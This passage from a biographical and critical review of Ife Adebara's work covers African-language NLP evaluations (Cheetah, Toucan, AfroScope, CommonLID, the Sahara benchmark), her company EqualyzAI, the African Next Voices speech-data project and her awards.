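By the team's count, Cheetah came first on 48 of 65 test sets, usually by a few points. According to the paper's conclusion, Cheetah's overall score is about three times that of the other models combined, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Some of its winning scores are also low. Its Yorùbá translations were the best of the five models', but their BLEU score of 7.83 means they shared little wording with the human translations.

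The missing-word tests are the only part of AfroNLG that covers all 517 languages, with 100 test examples in each. Cheetah barely beat mT0 when one piece was missing, and did clearly better when more than one could be missing. BLEU gives no credit for a different word that would fit equally well, so these scores may understate every model. These tests cannot show whether Cheetah can write a usable paragraph in a small language.

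Adebara and colleagues built 152 short English sentences from grammatical templates, such as "He left" and "She did not leave them". Cheetah and three other models translated them into Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá. Without knowing which model had produced each translation, evaluators rated it from one to five for faithfulness to the English and for fluency. Hausa and Yorùbá each had two evaluators, but Swahili had only one, a university lecturer with a doctorate in linguistics. Cheetah's translations were rated the most faithful and most fluent in all three languages.

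In their notes, the evaluators reported that the rival models often mishandled negatives, for example by turning "Sara did not leave" into the Hausa for "Sara left". Cheetah made a similar mistake in about 5 per cent of the Yorùbá negatives. It was much better than mT5 and mT0 at matching Hausa verbs to the gender of their subjects, but it repeatedly added objects to Hausa sentences that should have had none.

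An added object is sometimes correct in Yorùbá. "John slept" is *John sùn*, with no object, but "John prayed" is *John gbàdúrà*, whose verb combines *gbà* ("collect") and *àdúrà* ("prayer") and so already contains one. The evaluation also found a bias in Cheetah, which put *Arábìrin* ("female") before every "Sara" and nothing comparable before "Fred", although Yorùbá grammar does not mark gender. BLEU would count that as one wrong word. Recognizing what the word meant required a Yorùbá reader, and the team had evaluators for only three of the 517 languages.

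In *Toucan*, Elmadany, Adebara and Abdul-Mageed (2024) trained larger versions of Cheetah, with 1.2 and 3.7 billion parameters, and adapted them to translate among 43 African languages, Arabic, English and French. On a new benchmark with 156 language pairs, the largest Toucan scored 22.67 on a version of BLEU that counts word pieces, against 15.45 for an mT5 of the same size. Compared with published results for Aya, a model more than three times as large, it scored higher in 16 of the 24 comparisons printed (the text says 28). It scored higher in 11 of the 12 translations into English but only five of the 12 from English, the direction that matters most to people who want to read English material in their own language.

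### Language identification since AfroLID

The UBC group has since built a successor to AfroLID. Kwon and colleagues released AfroScope in 2026, with a dataset covering 640 African languages and several identifiers trained on it. Adebara is not one of its authors, although Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed had worked with her on AfroLID. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* also lists AfroScope as UBC's work. (A 2025 entry for a UBC identifier, IRCAI's *Language Identification Tool for African Languages* (2025), gives its coverage as more than 700 languages. It describes a similar design but does not use the name AfroScope.)

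AfroScope adds other collections to AfroLID's data and samples them so that Bible text falls to 53.5 per cent of the total. Kwon and colleagues retrained Adebara's models on the new data and compared them with the original AfroLID and with GlotLID, another group's identifier trained on data from about 2,000 languages worldwide. They also added a second stage for groups of easily confused languages, such as Kinyarwanda and Kirundi. When the first model has low confidence in its prediction and the predicted language belongs to one of these groups, a specialized model makes the final prediction. The table gives F1 scores, with the number of African languages in each test.

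| Identifier | AfroScope test (640) | FLORES+ translations (54) | Human rights declaration (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroLID, original | 69.04 | 61.96 | 56.61 |
| GlotLID | 71.85 | 95.25 | 74.01 |
| AfroLID, retrained | 95.82 | 95.06 | 74.61 |
| SERENGETI, retrained, with second stage | 97.87 | 97.44 | 77.91 |

The FLORES+ results are more revealing than the AfroScope ones, because the original AfroLID automatically scores zero on any language it doesn't cover and the AfroScope test comes from the same collection as the retrained models' data. Retraining AfroLID on GlotLID's data alone raised its FLORES+ score from 61.96 to 94.61, so its main weakness was its training data rather than its design. Specialized identifiers did far better than the general-purpose models that Kwon and colleagues tried, the best of which scored 47.40 on a smaller sample of the AfroScope test.

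AfroLID did worse in an independent study, *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 80 volunteers labelled web text in 109 languages from around the world. It scored 43.5 on the 23 of these languages that it covers, yet Kwon and colleagues reported a score of 90.51 on 25 African languages from the same dataset. The most likely explanation is that Kwon and colleagues used only the African sentences, whereas the full dataset includes languages such as Uzbek. AfroLID would give every Uzbek line an African label, which lowers its precision. If so, 90.51 measures how well AfroLID identifies the language of text already known to be African, while 43.5 is closer to its performance on the open web.

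Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also pooled six test sets and compared identifiers on the African languages they share. GlotLID scored 88.7 and AfroLID 71.8. On average, AfroLID wrongly applied a language's label to 0.7 per cent of the text in other languages, and GlotLID to 0.02 per cent. This difference matters a great deal for a rare language. If 100 pages in a million are in that language, AfroLID's error rate would add about 7,000 wrong pages to the collection, and GlotLID's about 200.

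GlotLID had some advantages in this comparison. Its training data probably overlapped with some of the tests, and the researchers had used it to help choose which web pages the volunteers would label. Even so, it averaged only 68.6 on the new web text across the 96 languages it covers. For many of the least-resourced languages, the only text available for testing is the religious text that identifiers such as GlotLID trained on, so nobody can yet measure how well these identifiers recognize those languages on ordinary web pages.

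## What has she done since the doctorate, and how has her work been recognised?

Adebara stayed at UBC for at least a year after defending her dissertation in January 2024. In February 2025, Simon Fraser University hosted her talk on multilingualism in NLP and described her as a research and teaching assistant at UBC. By 17 October 2025, when the magazine Down To Earth reprinted an article she had co-written, she was an assistant professor at the University of Alberta.

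Her tenure-track post at the University of Alberta is in the Department of Modern Languages and Cultural Studies, in the Faculty of Arts. The university's staff directory lists two of her courses, "Topics in Digital Theory and Culture" and "Language and Power", which covers how language supports economic, social and political power. She is also a fellow of Amii, whose profile of her lists speech processing, language policy and AI governance among her interests but gives no starting date for the fellowship.

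She has also been chief technology officer of two connected organisations in Nigeria. Data Science Nigeria is a non-profit that trains people in artificial intelligence and builds tools for health, education and government. EqualyzAI is a company she co-founded.

### EqualyzAI

Adebara co-founded EqualyzAI with Olubayo Adekanmbi, its chief executive and a former executive at the telecoms companies MTN and Airtel. He started Data Science Nigeria in 2016 with free training camps, and TechCabal's *The former MTN and Airtel executive who wants to democratise AI* describes EqualyzAI as its for-profit spin-off. Fintech Magazine Africa (2025) dates the company to January 2023, a year before Adebara finished her doctorate. The company launched publicly in Lagos on 21 February 2025, International Mother Language Day.

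The company aims to cover more than 75 African languages, each with at least a million speakers. This makes commercial sense, but it excludes most of the 517 languages in her doctoral systems, and small languages like Ojirami, where she started. In a press release of April 2025, EqualyzAI (2025) presented five products:

- Equalyz Crowd rewards native speakers for recording speech, correcting translations and labelling images.
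- AfroSLM 1.0 is a small language model, meaning one with relatively few parameters, for financial education in Yorùbá and Hausa.
- uLearn helps teachers write lesson plans, notes and quizzes in English and local languages.
- AgentZero is a customer-service chatbot intended to understand slang.
- LLMiner turns old recordings and scanned documents into tables that people can question in ordinary language.

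Adebara said in the release that AfroSLM beats Google Translate and other popular models at translating conversations about finance in Nigerian languages. The release includes no scores or description of a test. TechCabal's *International mother language day* (2025) reports that at the February launch, staff showed a financial conversation that Google Translate got wrong and AfroSLM got right. They also compared ChatGPT with Honey, the company's WhatsApp chatbot for advice on pregnancy and reproductive health, and Honey did better with slang. A specialized model would plausibly do better in a narrow field, but these were the company's own demonstrations, and showing it would take something like the blind evaluation that Adebara and her colleagues ran for Cheetah.

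EqualyzAI also claims to have built the world's first AI models designed from the ground up for African languages. This is hard to accept, since AfriBERTa and Adebara's own SERENGETI are older than the company. The same release promotes uLearn as an example of what developers can do with Llama 2, a general-purpose model from Meta.

The case for its data is stronger. The company argues that many models for African languages are trained on scraped web pages, religious texts and radio broadcasts, and so don't reflect how people talk. AfroLID has this weakness because its training text is mostly religious. TechCabal reports that Equalyz Crowd has collected more than 900 hours of speech in Yorùbá and Nigerian-accented English from a community of over 10,000 contributors. Asked at the launch how the company would keep errors and discrimination out of its data, Adekanmbi said that expert linguists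 review it in two stages. However, Oluwaseun Nifemi, a senior data scientist at the company, called crowdsourcing slow and resource-intensive in the interview *5 Minutes with Oluwaseun Nifemi*.

Adebara has continued to publish with Adekanmbi. ML Anthology's *Adekanmbi, Olubayo* lists two workshop papers they wrote with others in 2025. One evaluates speech recognition for children with speech impairments, and the other evaluates AI translation of English scientific texts into Nigerian Pidgin.

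### The Sahara benchmark

Adebara's main study since the doctorate, *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025), tests large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. It uses a benchmark called Sahara, which the team assembled from 30 public datasets. Sahara has 16 tasks in four groups: classifying texts, generating text, answering questions, and labelling individual words, for example as names or parts of speech.

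Sahara covers 517 languages, but as with her earlier benchmarks, most of them appear in only one task, language identification. Only 45 languages have more than one dataset, with Amharic having the most at 11, followed by Yorùbá with ten and Hausa with nine. For the other 472 languages, Sahara tests only whether a model can recognize the language.

The team tested 13 models. Anyone can download eleven of them, which range from a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion. The other two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are proprietary. The team put a few solved examples in each prompt and asked for one more answer, without training the models on the tasks. A translation prompt, for instance, had five Tigrinya sentences with their Somali translations, followed by a sixth to translate. The team used 600 randomly chosen test items for each task. The table gives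 average scores for the four best models.

| Group of tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 60.06 | 53.47 | 55.53 | 45.73 |
| Generating text | 20.31 | 10.16 | 16.75 | 17.52 |
| Answering questions | 59.63 | 56.05 | 45.90 | 56.66 |
| Labelling words | 15.40 | 28.11 | 24.11 | 17.71 |
| Overall | 38.85 | 36.94 | 35.57 | 34.40 |

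(The individual results for Command R+ on answering questions average 47.40, not the printed 45.90. Correcting this would not change the ranking.)

The overall scores are only a rough guide, because they average percentages of correct answers with measures such as BLEU, on which even a good translation scores far below 100. Scores on individual tasks are more informative. Claude answered 85.19 per cent of reading-comprehension questions correctly but solved only 22.34 per cent of school mathematics problems. It was right 82.65 per cent of the time when asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, while the smallest Llama model scored 32.04 per cent on that task, about the same as guessing.

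Larger models usually did better, but not always. Aya 23, with 35 billion parameters, averaged 16.70 overall, while a Llama model with three billion averaged 20.05. Claude's results for labelling words are also odd. It scored 16.94 at finding names, against 49.71 for Gemma 2 (27B), even though Claude was much better at translation and reading comprehension. Claude may have recognised the names but not given its answers in the required format, though the paper does not investigate this.

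Claude was much better at translating out of African languages than into them. It averaged about 19 BLEU into English, but only about 9 into African languages from English and 11 from French. Adebara and colleagues conclude that even the best model is worse at writing African languages than at understanding them. Toucan had shown a similar imbalance in comparison with Aya.

On language identification, GPT-4o did best with 20.56 per cent and Claude scored 13.34. Claude reached an F1 score of 50 on only about 50 of the 517 languages. The team point out that many African languages have several names, so a model that gives the wrong name may still have learned something about the language. The sample of 600 sentences provides little more than one for each of the 517 languages, which is far too few to compare them, and the team do not say whether the scores for individual languages came from a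 larger set. Even a task with 16 languages would have only about 38 items for each.

The study did not include SERENGETI, Cheetah or Toucan, so it cannot show whether models built for African languages would have done better. Its scores are also dated, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024 and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger models. The team set up a public leaderboard to keep the results current, but it accepts only models that anyone can download.

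Other researchers have since released tests of abilities that Sahara does not cover. *AfriSUD* (2026) is a collection of treebanks for evaluating models on African languages, the kind of resource Adebara could not find for Yorùbá when she wrote her master's thesis. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) tests speech-to-speech translation in Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yorùbá. According to the paper, leaving out Yorùbá's tone marks and underdots often makes computer-generated speech worse, which supports Adebara's concern about removing accents, at least for programs that pronounce the words.

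### Does language policy explain the gaps?

Adebara and colleagues use Sahara to extend the 2022 argument about language policy and data, adding that the amount of data determines how well models perform in a language. They describe the evaluation as concrete evidence for changing policy, but the study shows at most an association between policy and the amount of data, and between the amount of data and performance.

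For the first step, from policy to data, they observe that the 45 languages with several datasets generally have official status or are spoken by a large majority in their countries. As in 2022, the number of speakers could explain this instead. Nigerian Pidgin has a great many speakers but no official status in Nigeria, and Sahara still includes Pidgin data for translation, summaries, headlines, sentiment and finding names.

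The second step, from data to performance, is uncertain for a different reason. The team counted the public datasets available for each language, most of which researchers built for particular tasks. They did not measure how much text in each language the models had learned from, which one would expect to matter most. Their count does not predict the best results either. Amharic has the most datasets, but the models generally handled Swahili and Afrikaans best. Afrikaans may be easier for them because it is close to Dutch, and Amharic may be harder because it has its own script. Neither factor has much to do with current policy.

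The paper contains no statistical test, and it again lacks a comparison between languages of similar size. A study could also follow a language before and after a government began using it in schools or offices, to see whether the amount of text grew and models improved. Policy probably affects data, for the reasons Adebara gave in 2022, but Sahara adds little to the evidence.

The study makes a better case about data quality. Many of the datasets are translations from English or French, and their labels do not always fit the new language. Yorùbá has few adjectives, for example, so an English adjective may become a noun or a verb, which makes its original label wrong. The study recommends building datasets with native speakers, from material those speakers produce themselves.

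### African Next Voices

Adebara was already working on a project of this kind, African Next Voices, which collects recordings for speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text. The Gates Foundation, its main funder, provided a $2.2 million grant, and Meta gave further support. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper on Meta's speech recognizer for more than 1,600 languages, names Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria as the project's leaders.

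According to TRT World's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* (2025), Adebara co-leads the Nigerian part of the project. Vukosi Marivate leads the South African part and Lilian Wanzare leads the Kenyan part. The three described the project in an October 2025 article for The Conversation, *African languages for AI* (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025).

They collect both spontaneous and read speech, on everyday subjects as well as health, farming and finance. In Kenya, Wanzare's team shows people pictures and asks them to describe them in their own language, which avoids the bookish style of much written text. Data Science Nigeria covers Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá and Bambara, the last with help from the organisation RobotsMali. The Kenyan team covers five languages and the South African team seven.

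That makes 17, although TRT World and Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) both reported 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. The project's size also depends on what is included. Lanfrica, which catalogues African language resources, counted 24 languages in seven countries and more than 18,000 hours in a later review cited in Way With Words' *African Speech Data Is Reaching a New Level*. For the Nigerian languages alone, Data Science Nigeria's *Academic Research* lists a paper, submitted to a 2026 workshop, on 2,500 hours of speech in four languages.

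The project follows several recommendations that Adebara and Abdul-Mageed made in 2022. Marivate and colleagues say that speakers give informed consent and receive fair pay and clear terms on the rights to their data. Developers can use the recordings freely, whereas EqualyzAI describes its datasets as proprietary. Afrocentric NLP requires communities to shape such projects, but the article does not explain who chose the languages and subjects, so it is hard to tell how far communities shaped this one.

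Adebara's recent views on AI governance mostly concern data and access. In the article, she and her co-authors warn that systems that barely understand a language can be unsafe as well as inaccurate. They also call for small, energy-efficient models, and for students and researchers to have lasting access to computing power, training materials and suitable data licences. They see data collection as only the first step, and say the harder task now is making separate tools work together in products people use.

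### Service and awards

According to Amii's profile of her, Adebara helps organise the Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP workshop and contributes to UNESCO's International Decade of Indigenous Languages (2022–2032) as an ad hoc member. The profile does not give start dates for these roles or describe what she has done in them.

The profile also lists two awards. One is a place in the Global Top 100 Outstanding AI Solutions of IRCAI, an artificial intelligence research centre under UNESCO's auspices. Data Science Nigeria's *Our Team* page describes it as a "Top 10" award for AfroLID and SERENGETI. Both could be right if the two systems were rated in the top ten of the 100. Neither page gives the year. EqualyzAI's press release calls her "a UNESCO award recipient", which probably refers to this award and, if so, overstates UNESCO's role.

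The other is the AI for Good Diversity, Equity & Inclusion AI Leader of the Year award for 2023. The profile does not identify the organisation that gave it or the work it honoured. Going by its date, the award came before she completed her doctorate.
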